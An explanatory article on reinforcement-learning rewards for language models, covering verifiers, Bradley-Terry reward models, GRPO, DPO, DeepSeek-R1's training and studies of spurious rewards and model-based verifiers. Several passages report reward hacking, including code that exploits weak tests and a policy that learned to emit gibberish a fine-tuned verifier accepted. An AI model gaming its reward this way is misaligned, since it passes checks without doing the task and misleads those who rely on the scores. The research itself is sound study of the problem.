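# Verifiable rewards, learned reward models and regret-based preference learning for language models

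## How a language model is trained on a reward

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring what it does, and making behaviour that, on this score, called the reward, does well more likely. Developers apply them to large language models late in training, after a model has learnt to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing an answer with a known one or by running code against tests. No such program exists for most writing, advice and conversation, so developers train a second model on judgements made by people or by other models, and use its output as the reward.

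A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible next move a probability, so the model being trained is the policy, written π. The text it starts from is the prompt, x, and the text it produces is the response, y. The probability of the response given the prompt, π(y | x), is the product of the response's token probabilities. The reward, r(x, y), is a single number for the prompt and response together.

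### The objective

Most methods do not maximise the reward alone. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy π_ref, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

expected reward − α × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expected reward is an average over training prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π gives more probability to responses that were improbable under π_ref. The weight α, which many papers write as β, is the extra reward needed to offset one unit of divergence.

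*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty on drifting from the starting model. A learned reward is accurate only on responses that resemble its training data, and without the penalty the policy will move away from those responses. The policy may also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty because a program that checks answers is as accurate on unfamiliar responses as on familiar ones. This also saves the memory needed for a second model. *DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it too, because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning may end up far from its starting point anyway.

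Dropping the penalty can weaken a model's other skills, because even a sound check protects only the skill it measures. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of how one family of open models was trained, Nathan Lambert and colleagues trained models on automatically checked school mathematics with a range of penalties. In most of their comparisons, the models that moved furthest from their starting point scored lower on average across a broad set of tests.

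### Rewards from a verifier

A verifier is a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, and the simplest kind returns 1 or 0. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model can use any reasoning as long as it puts its final answer in a marked box. A short pattern-matching rule extracts the contents of the box, and the reward is 1 if they equal 77. For a programming task, the verifier runs the code on inputs with known outputs. Some developers give a reward only when every test passes, while others give one in proportion to the number passed.

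In *Tulu 3*, Lambert and colleagues introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They kept the usual objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. Their roughly 30,000 prompts came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and a set of instructions with constraints that a program can test. The reward for a correct answer was 10 instead of 1. This is equivalent to dividing α by ten, since only the ratio of reward to penalty affects which policy is best.

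The 8-billion-parameter model improved on mathematics, rising from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH. Its average over all evaluations rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve. Adding a learned reward model's scores to the verifier's made the results noisier, and the verifier alone did better on GSM8K.

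*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the main advantage of RLVR is that it avoids reward-model error, and identifies one remaining failure, in which an answer passes the check without being correct, such as code that exploits weak tests. This failure can take many forms because a verifier tests only what its designer thought to test. For example, the answer 77 earns full reward even if the reasoning before it is unsound.

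### Rewards from comparisons

Where no program can check the answer, developers collect comparisons. A rater, an expert or another language model looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The two responses with their label form a preference pair. A reward model turns many such pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs one number in place of a next token. The link between scores and choices is a formula from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's work of 1952:

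P(A preferred to B) = logistic(score A − score B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a 3-point lead gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P for each label, where P is the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, and training changes the scores more in the second case.

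The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choice as scores of 2 and 1. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt would fit the data equally well. The scores of responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a tax answer, therefore can't be meaningfully compared unless something else puts them on a common scale.

The formula is also a strong simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats it as a local approximation to a complicated process and does not claim that human values reduce to one number. When a rater chooses between two answers to a medical question, the label does not show how much caution and brevity each counted. Scores also cannot represent every pattern of choice. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any three scores will get at least one of those comparisons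 wrong. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry form, the best-fitting reward model depends on which responses were sampled, so two teams with the same raters could arrive at different rewards.

Fitting a reward model also hides disagreement between people. If six of ten raters always choose A and the other four always choose B, the fitted gap between the rewards for A and B is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all ten raters each chose A 60% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares such a reward model to a hidden social welfare function, a rule that combines many people's interests into one ranking and can take effect without anyone having chosen it.

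### A group-relative update in numbers

To update the model's parameters, a training algorithm commonly samples a response and makes it more probable if its reward is above a baseline, or less probable if its reward is below it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a value model, a separate network typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

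Take eight sampled answers to one mathematics problem, two of them correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6) / 8, or 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

- each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The eight numbers sum to zero. Every token in a correct answer then receives +1.73 and every token in a wrong one −0.58, and the update makes tokens with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable. A clipping rule, inherited from PPO, limits how far one round can push these probabilities. At the usual setting of 20 per cent, if a token in a correct answer starts the round with probability 0.01, its +1.73 stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 0.012.

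GRPO works with either verifiable rewards or a learned reward model. Shao and colleagues first ran it with a learned reward model and 64 responses per question, and their 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so each difference is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, however much compute it took to generate. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the probability that all G answers in a group get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem solved 5 per cent of the time and groups of eight, that is 66 per cent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with published solve rates for one Llama model. At a group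 size of eight, 44 per cent of groups would have identical rewards. Larger groups help only up to a point, because the model solved 11 per cent of the problems either always or never in 64 attempts.

*DAPO* discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with both. Adding this step raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, from 42 to 50. It was the last of several changes added one after another, so the gain may depend partly on the earlier ones.

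Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. Liu and colleagues point out that it gives more weight to prompts that are nearly always or nearly never solved, since their rewards vary least. They call this a difficulty bias and remove the division. They also remove GRPO's averaging over response length, which makes the penalty per token for a wrong answer smaller in a long response than in a short one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes prompts with such lopsided results as dominating the update. Bay and Yearick's algebra leads to the milder conclusion that the division raises the relative weight of these prompts, but evenly split ones still produce the largest updates. For rewards of 0 and 1, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. Other things being equal,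 a group split seven to one therefore produces an update about 66 per cent as large as an even split does under GRPO, and 44 per cent as large without the division.

The extra weight on extreme prompts may even help. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the solve rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 99 per cent, compared with 88 per cent without the division. However, each policy in the simulation was a single adjustable number, not a language model.

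### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs to optimise the penalised objective, without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO in three steps.

Suppose first that someone could write down the reward. The policy that maximises expected reward minus α times the KL divergence would then be the reference policy, reweighted:

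π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / α) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective gives α log Z(x) − α KL(π ‖ π_opt) for each prompt. Only the second term depends on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective. For example, suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of one half each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With α = 1, the best policy picks the better response 73 per cent of the time. Halving α raises this to 88 per cent.

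Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. The second step leaves it in place and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = α log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α log Z(x)

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, and α log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels:

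P(A preferred to B) = logistic(α log[π_opt(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − α log[π_opt(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

Every remaining term on the right-hand side is a probability that a language model can compute. DPO replaces π_opt with the policy being trained and minimises −log P over the recorded choices, as when fitting a reward model. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so P is 0.5 for every pair. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, with α = 0.1, P rises only to 0.53. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order change the parameters more. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

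DPO needs no separate reward model and does not sample new responses during training. In *Tulu 3*, a PPO run against a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO's scores were comparable but slightly lower, though Lambert and colleagues had not tuned its setup much and thought they could improve it.

The derivation of DPO assumes that raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so cyclic preferences and averaged-out disagreements are as much a difficulty for DPO as for an explicit reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes this point about whose preferences count. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so nobody labels the new kinds of response that the policy produces as it changes.

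### Value, action value and advantage

So far a response has been one thing with one reward. Reinforcement learning also has terms for judging a decision partway through. A state is the situation at the moment of choice, an action is what the policy does there, and the return is the sum of the rewards that follow. Three quantities build on these:

- the state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy carries on as usual
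- the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual
- the advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state

For example, a model halfway through a problem might receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If it factorises the equation, it reaches a correct answer 80 per cent of the time. If it guesses at a substitution, it does so 30 per cent of the time, so the action values are 0.8 and 0.3. If the policy chooses each action half the time, the state value is 0.55, and the advantages are +0.25 and −0.25.

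The figures change if actions are compared with optimal behaviour. Suppose that 80 per cent after factorising and 30 per cent after guessing are also the best that any continuation could achieve. The optimal value of the state is then 0.8, so factorising has an optimal advantage of 0 and guessing has one of −0.5. The best action always has an optimal advantage of zero, and worse actions have negative ones. The regret of a decision is its optimal advantage with the sign reversed, and some researchers think regret is what people judge when they state a preference. Methods that keep the KL penalty include it in the definition of value. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024), for example, defines the optimal value of a state as the expected future reward minus the future penalty.

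GRPO uses a rough version of the same idea. The group mean of 0.25 estimates the value of the prompt, and each answer's reward minus that mean is a single-sample estimate of that answer's advantage.

Whether these terms add anything depends on what counts as an action. *From r to Q* (2024) describes two usual choices. The first treats the whole response as one action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit, with one decision and one reward. The original form of DPO takes this approach. The second treats each token as an action. The state is then the prompt plus everything written so far, and adding the new token to that text gives the next state, with no randomness. As a middle option, developers can treat each reasoning step as an action.

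A single reward at the end of a response gives little information about which step earned it. Under GRPO, a correct line of algebra in a wrong answer gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that made it wrong. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) includes a worst-case calculation of how much this lengthens the search for the best response. With ten possible tokens and responses five tokens long, a learner given only whole-response scores may have to try all 100,000 responses to be sure of the best, while a reward for each token can shrink the search considerably. Shao and colleagues tried scoring each reasoning step with another learned model, but this brings back the possibility of reward-model error.

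### From checkable tasks to comparisons

Tasks vary in how well their results can be checked, and for the most checkable ones a rule is enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists symbolic mathematics, formal proofs, unit tests, database lookups and the outcomes of games. A checkable task need not have a single right answer, since many different programs can pass the same tests. Lambert recalls that his team first meant to call the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards", and he distinguishes the final name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", because an answer can be verified even when it isn't the only right one.

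Rewording a question can move it into this group. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite competition problems so that each answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b) / c, the model changed the problem to require a + b + c, which a program can read without error.

Other questions have a known answer that can be worded in many ways, such as the cause of a disease or the holding of a court case. Requiring an exact match would reject correct paraphrases, so developers have a model compare the response with a reference answer. Some tasks have no reference answer, but someone can write down what the response should do. A letter to a patient, for example, might have to name the drug, give the dose and explain when to seek help. A list of such criteria for one prompt is called a rubric, and a judge model scores the response against it.

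For the tasks that are hardest to verify, the only available training data are comparisons between answers. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. Scoring the explanation means weighing clarity, completeness and helpfulness, and two competent economists could rank the same pair of answers differently. The reward therefore comes from a model trained on earlier choices between answers. The policy, which is the language model being trained, can raise this reward without explaining anything better, which is known as reward hacking.

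## DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with both kinds of reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Its developers used a verifier's reward for mathematics, programming and logic, and a learned reward for general requests such as writing. They later published a detailed account of both rewards in *Nature*. The name RLVR had first appeared two months before R1's release in *Tulu 3*, where RLVR was a final stage after supervised training and preference tuning. Lambert describes that stage as a small run that people now see as a precursor of reasoning models such as R1. DeepSeek used the same kind of reward from the start of training and on a much larger scale.

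The *Nature* article *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers two models, R1-Zero and R1. Both began from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. R1-Zero learned from verifiers alone. R1 went through several training stages, and only the last used learned reward models.

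### R1-Zero

Developers usually train a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this step for R1-Zero because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Their prompt asked the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

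- an accuracy reward for a correct final answer
- a format reward for putting the reasoning inside its markers

The content of the reasoning had no effect on the reward.

The paper's supplement describes the reinforcement learning prompts and how the team checked answers to each type. The 26,000 mathematics questions had numbers, expressions or equations as answers, and the verifier compared the model's answers with references. The team left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. For 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, the verifier ran the code against tests. The 22,000 science questions were multiple-choice, and the 15,000 logic problems could all be checked automatically.

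A rule-based check can still depend on a model's work. For part of R1's later training data, the team gathered 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites. These sites keep their tests private, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs. The team discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that exposed faults in known incorrect solutions. This makes the tests better at catching mistakes that contestants have already made, but they could still miss new kinds.

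Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the models also takes more computing power and complicates the process. They had also tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning, but steps in general reasoning were hard to define and to check for correctness. Labels from models were sometimes poor, and labels from people were too slow to collect at scale.

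Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers to each, and GRPO computed the update from the rewards. The KL penalty had a weight (β) of 0.001. Guo and colleagues replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement. R1-Zero could therefore move far from its starting point over the full 10,400 steps.

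Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7 per cent. The average human competitor scored 37.8 per cent. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent, while accuracy on the easier ones quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there.

The model also wrote longer responses as training went on, although it wasn't rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues describe a sudden rise in "wait" as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink its work. The word was rare until about step 4,000 and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the response length jumped. Some of the late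 improvement therefore came from the higher limit, which may also have encouraged the rethinking.

AIME 2024 took place before July 2024, when the base model's training text ends, so the model could have seen the exam's questions. The team removed about six million mathematical texts that shared word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases. The Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad of 2024 is a cleaner test because it took place after the cut-off. R1-Zero scored 88.1 per cent on it, compared with 43.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model and had conventional later training.

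The same approach did not work on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of the same training. Another copy of that model scored 72.6 per cent after learning to imitate R1's responses instead. The verifier can reward only answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, which may be why a capable starting model matters so much.

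### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's responses were often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. It also did poorly on tasks outside the reach of its verifiers. R1's training alternated between supervised learning and reinforcement learning to correct this, and the team measured the model after each stage:

| Model | Stage just completed | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
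|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Verifiers only | 77.9 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Thousands of rewritten examples | 59.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Verifiers and a language reward | 74.0 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | 800,000 supervised examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Verifiers and learned rewards | 79.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

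Codeforces is a programming contest site, and IF-Eval measures whether a model follows instructions about format. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a GPT-4 model compares pairs of responses to open-ended requests.

To train Dev1, the team used correct responses from R1-Zero that people and language models had rewritten in a more conversational style. Training on these examples greatly improved instruction-following but lowered the AIME score by 19 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples.

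Reinforcement learning with verifiers then recovered most of that loss in Dev2. This stage added a language reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. A program can compute this reward, but it measures readability rather than correctness. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores. The team accepted the drop because people preferred the result.

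The next stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples, sampled from the model after its first round of reinforcement learning and filtered for correctness. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar work. The team trained DeepSeek-V3 Base on both sets instead of continuing from Dev2, so the final model benefited from the earlier reinforcement learning through the reasoning examples.

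R1's developers disclosed more about its training than most developers do. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full training details. He writes that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training, and that some developers train specialised models and merge their weights into one model.

### The learned rewards

The last stage added learned rewards for general requests. The supplement lists 66,000 prompts for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. The helpfulness prompts include creative writing, editing, factual questions and role-play. Each group had its own reward model to score the responses.

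The team trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs for questions that did not require reasoning. To label the pairs, they prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write its own answer first, then compare the two responses and choose one of five verdicts, from A being significantly better to B being significantly better. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order to counter position bias. The team averaged the four scores and kept only pairs with a difference above 1. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour longer text.

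These steps reduce random error and two known biases. They do not remove a consistent preference in DeepSeek-V3's judgements, since it would affect all four in the same way. For example, if DeepSeek-V3 rated answers with a confident tone higher, the reward model would probably learn to score them higher too.

The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts, each with a response labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It scored each response on its own instead of comparing pairs. It scored the whole response, including the reasoning, because harmful content could appear there. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with how DeepSeek-R1 reasoned.

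Guo and colleagues write the combined reward as a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward is the accuracy and format score from R1-Zero. The general reward is a format score plus the output of either the helpfulness or the safety model, depending on the prompt's dataset. The main score therefore comes from the verifier for an answer to a mathematics question and from the helpfulness model for a poem. Both kinds of reward shape the same parameters, but they do not normally conflict on the same response.

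The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. They had found that training longer on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In an example from the supplement, a run of about 700 steps with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the trained model's success rate on Codeforces problems fell.

That result shows that a learned reward can rise while the model loses ability, but it leaves the cause uncertain. Codeforces measures programming, and the reward model was supposed to measure helpfulness. The policy may have found responses that scored higher on the reward model without being more helpful, which is how Guo and colleagues interpret the result. It may also have lost programming skill because it was training on something else, which can happen even with a sound reward. Human ratings of the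 same responses would help distinguish the two explanations.

The final stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7, but the AIME score by only 1.7. The reward models may not account for all of these gains, because they were used only in the last 400 steps, after 1,300 steps without them. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are also not fully independent of the training, since both rely on a language model's preferences and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. Human votes provide a separate check. In January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, after an adjustment for style and length. This supports the claim that people liked R1's responses, but it can't show how much the last 400 steps contributed.

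For tasks without a reliable reward, Guo and colleagues relied on supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They consider scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open problem.

### Whether correct rewards caused the gains

R1-Zero's score rose while it was being rewarded for correct answers, but this does not prove that it rose because the rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by replacing the verifier with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Lambert was one of the researchers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps with GRPO and measured the change on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

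| Reward | Responses that earn 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the model's most common earlier answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Those matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, at random | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, while correct rewards added 15.3. Correct rewards had a much clearer advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after all the models' training data ended. The alternative rewards changed scores there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

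The effect also depended on the model family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under most of the rewards, including incorrect labels. Two versions of OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, changed little under spurious rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones. Meta's Llama 3 models gained little or got worse under spurious rewards. Smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards.

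A revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, attributes the random-reward result to the clipping rule in GRPO. Random rewards raise each token's probability about as often as they lower it, so the changes should cancel on average, but clipping prevents this. At the usual setting of 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so the rule can stop this token's probability from falling but never from rising. For an improbable token, both limits can take effect. Overall, clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

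Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, even though it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90 per cent. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, even a rise to 100 per cent would have lifted the overall score only from 49.4 to 60.9, a gain of 11.5 points. The actual gain was 21.4 points, so the answers written in code must also have become more accurate.

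*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) later reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little or no benefit for Llama 3.1. It also found that the Qwen model scored much lower when prompts used its official chat template. Some of the apparent improvement in such experiments may therefore come from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed.

Memorisation is another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports a test in which models saw the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1. On a benchmark free of memorised problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards might therefore have helped the Qwen model recall solutions it had already seen.

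Memorisation does not explain every case. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that spurious rewards can help even without contaminated test questions. They find that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone does not improve its answers. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Llama also benefited from spurious rewards on two reasoning tasks, and it almost never wrote code before or after training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. This suggests that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

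*Checking the Checkers* calls the cause unresolved, partly because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It concludes that benchmarks older than a model can make almost any reward look useful. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a random-reward run as a control.

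These results weaken the case that R1-Zero's rise on AIME 2024 came entirely from correct rewards, but other evidence suggests that correct rewards mattered. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the team set the clipping limit at 10 instead of the usual 0.2. A probability could therefore grow elevenfold before the upper limit applied, so the clipping effect should have been small. R1-Zero's high score on the Chinese olympiad is also difficult to explain by memorisation.

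Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, for about 10,000 steps. It scored 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. That 13.5-point difference is well above any gain from spurious rewards on the same test. The comparison is imperfect because Guo and colleagues trained for far longer and the two versions were trained differently after the base model. Running R1-Zero with random rewards would be a more direct test.

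## Questions with a known answer that no rule can check

R1-Zero was trained only on questions whose answers a program could check, which leaves out many questions in medicine, law, economics and science. For example, if the reference answer to a diagnosis question is "heart attack", an exact-match rule will reject "myocardial infarction". In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated that only 60.3 per cent of their mathematics exam questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. Across a wider range of subjects, the figure was 45.4 per cent.

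A model-based verifier is a language model that compares responses with the reference answer. It recognises more correct answers than a rule does, but the policy can learn to produce wrong responses that the verifier marks as correct.

### Correct answers that rules reject

A verifier gives a false negative when it rejects a correct answer and a false positive when it accepts a wrong one. Researchers usually report recall and precision. False negatives lower recall, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and false positives lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

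Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both in mathematics, where rules should work best. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training collections, sampled responses from several models and had GPT-4o judge whether each response matched the reference answer. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 GPT-4o labels and nearly always agreed with them, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.93.

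Huang and colleagues then ran three widely used rule-based verifiers on the responses of a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Precision was about 99 per cent or higher for all three. Recall depended on how much mathematical notation the rules could interpret. For example, the rules rejected 45° where the reference answer was π/4. The simplest verifier, which mostly compares text, accepted 86 per cent of correct answers on average and 78 per cent on the hardest collection. The other two averaged 92 and 93 per cent. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. On general questions from fields such as physics and finance, the three verifiers accepted only 35, 58 and 47 per cent of correct answers.

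A false negative can mislead training. Suppose that two of eight sampled answers are correct, but the verifier rejects one of them because of its wording. Under GRPO, the accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, including the other correct one. The update therefore makes sound reasoning less probable. If a verifier always rejects the same notation, the policy can easily learn to use another. Adapting is harder when the expected wording changes from question to question, as it does in law or medicine.

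### Model-based verifiers during training

Because rules are rarely wrong when they accept an answer, Huang and colleagues tested model-based verifiers on the answers that the rules had rejected. A general 7-billion-parameter reasoning model recognised 59 per cent of the correct answers among them (its recall), and 79 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct (its precision). A smaller model called general-verifier, which other researchers had fine-tuned for this task, had a recall of 86 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier of their own, raising its recall from 49 to 62 per cent and its precision from 68 to 73 per cent.

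They then used these models in training. The rules judged each answer first, and the model judged only those that the rules rejected. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on two mathematics collections and one of general science. The table gives the best result of each run, as an average over six mathematics benchmarks or, for the science run, as the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

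| Verifier | DeepScaleR (maths) | Skywork-OR1 (maths) | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the team's fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding general-verifier helped most in science, where the rules missed more than half of the correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which compares a rule-based verifier with 13 model-based ones, likewise finds that a strong verifier model matters most when answers are hard to check.

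The team's own verifier did much worse, even though fine-tuning had made it more accurate on fixed data. Before fine-tuning, the same model had produced a score of 57.3 on DeepScaleR, the best result on that collection. With the fine-tuned version, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's ratings of the policy's responses later fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce a single symbol or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

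A fixed test set contains few answers of this kind, because its answers are models' attempts to solve the problems. During reinforcement learning, the policy can produce one by chance. If the verifier accepts it and rejects the other seven answers in a group of eight, GRPO gives it the same advantage, +2.65, that a correct answer would get. The policy then becomes more likely to repeat it, so an error too rare to affect measured precision can become common enough to dominate training.

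Huang and colleagues tested for such weaknesses directly by writing 13 kinds of deceptive answer for 471 problems. The general-verifier model accepted 28.5 per cent of one kind, although there had been no sign of reward hacking in training. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model was also easy to fool. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover such answers, in which case a stronger policy might fool the same verifier.

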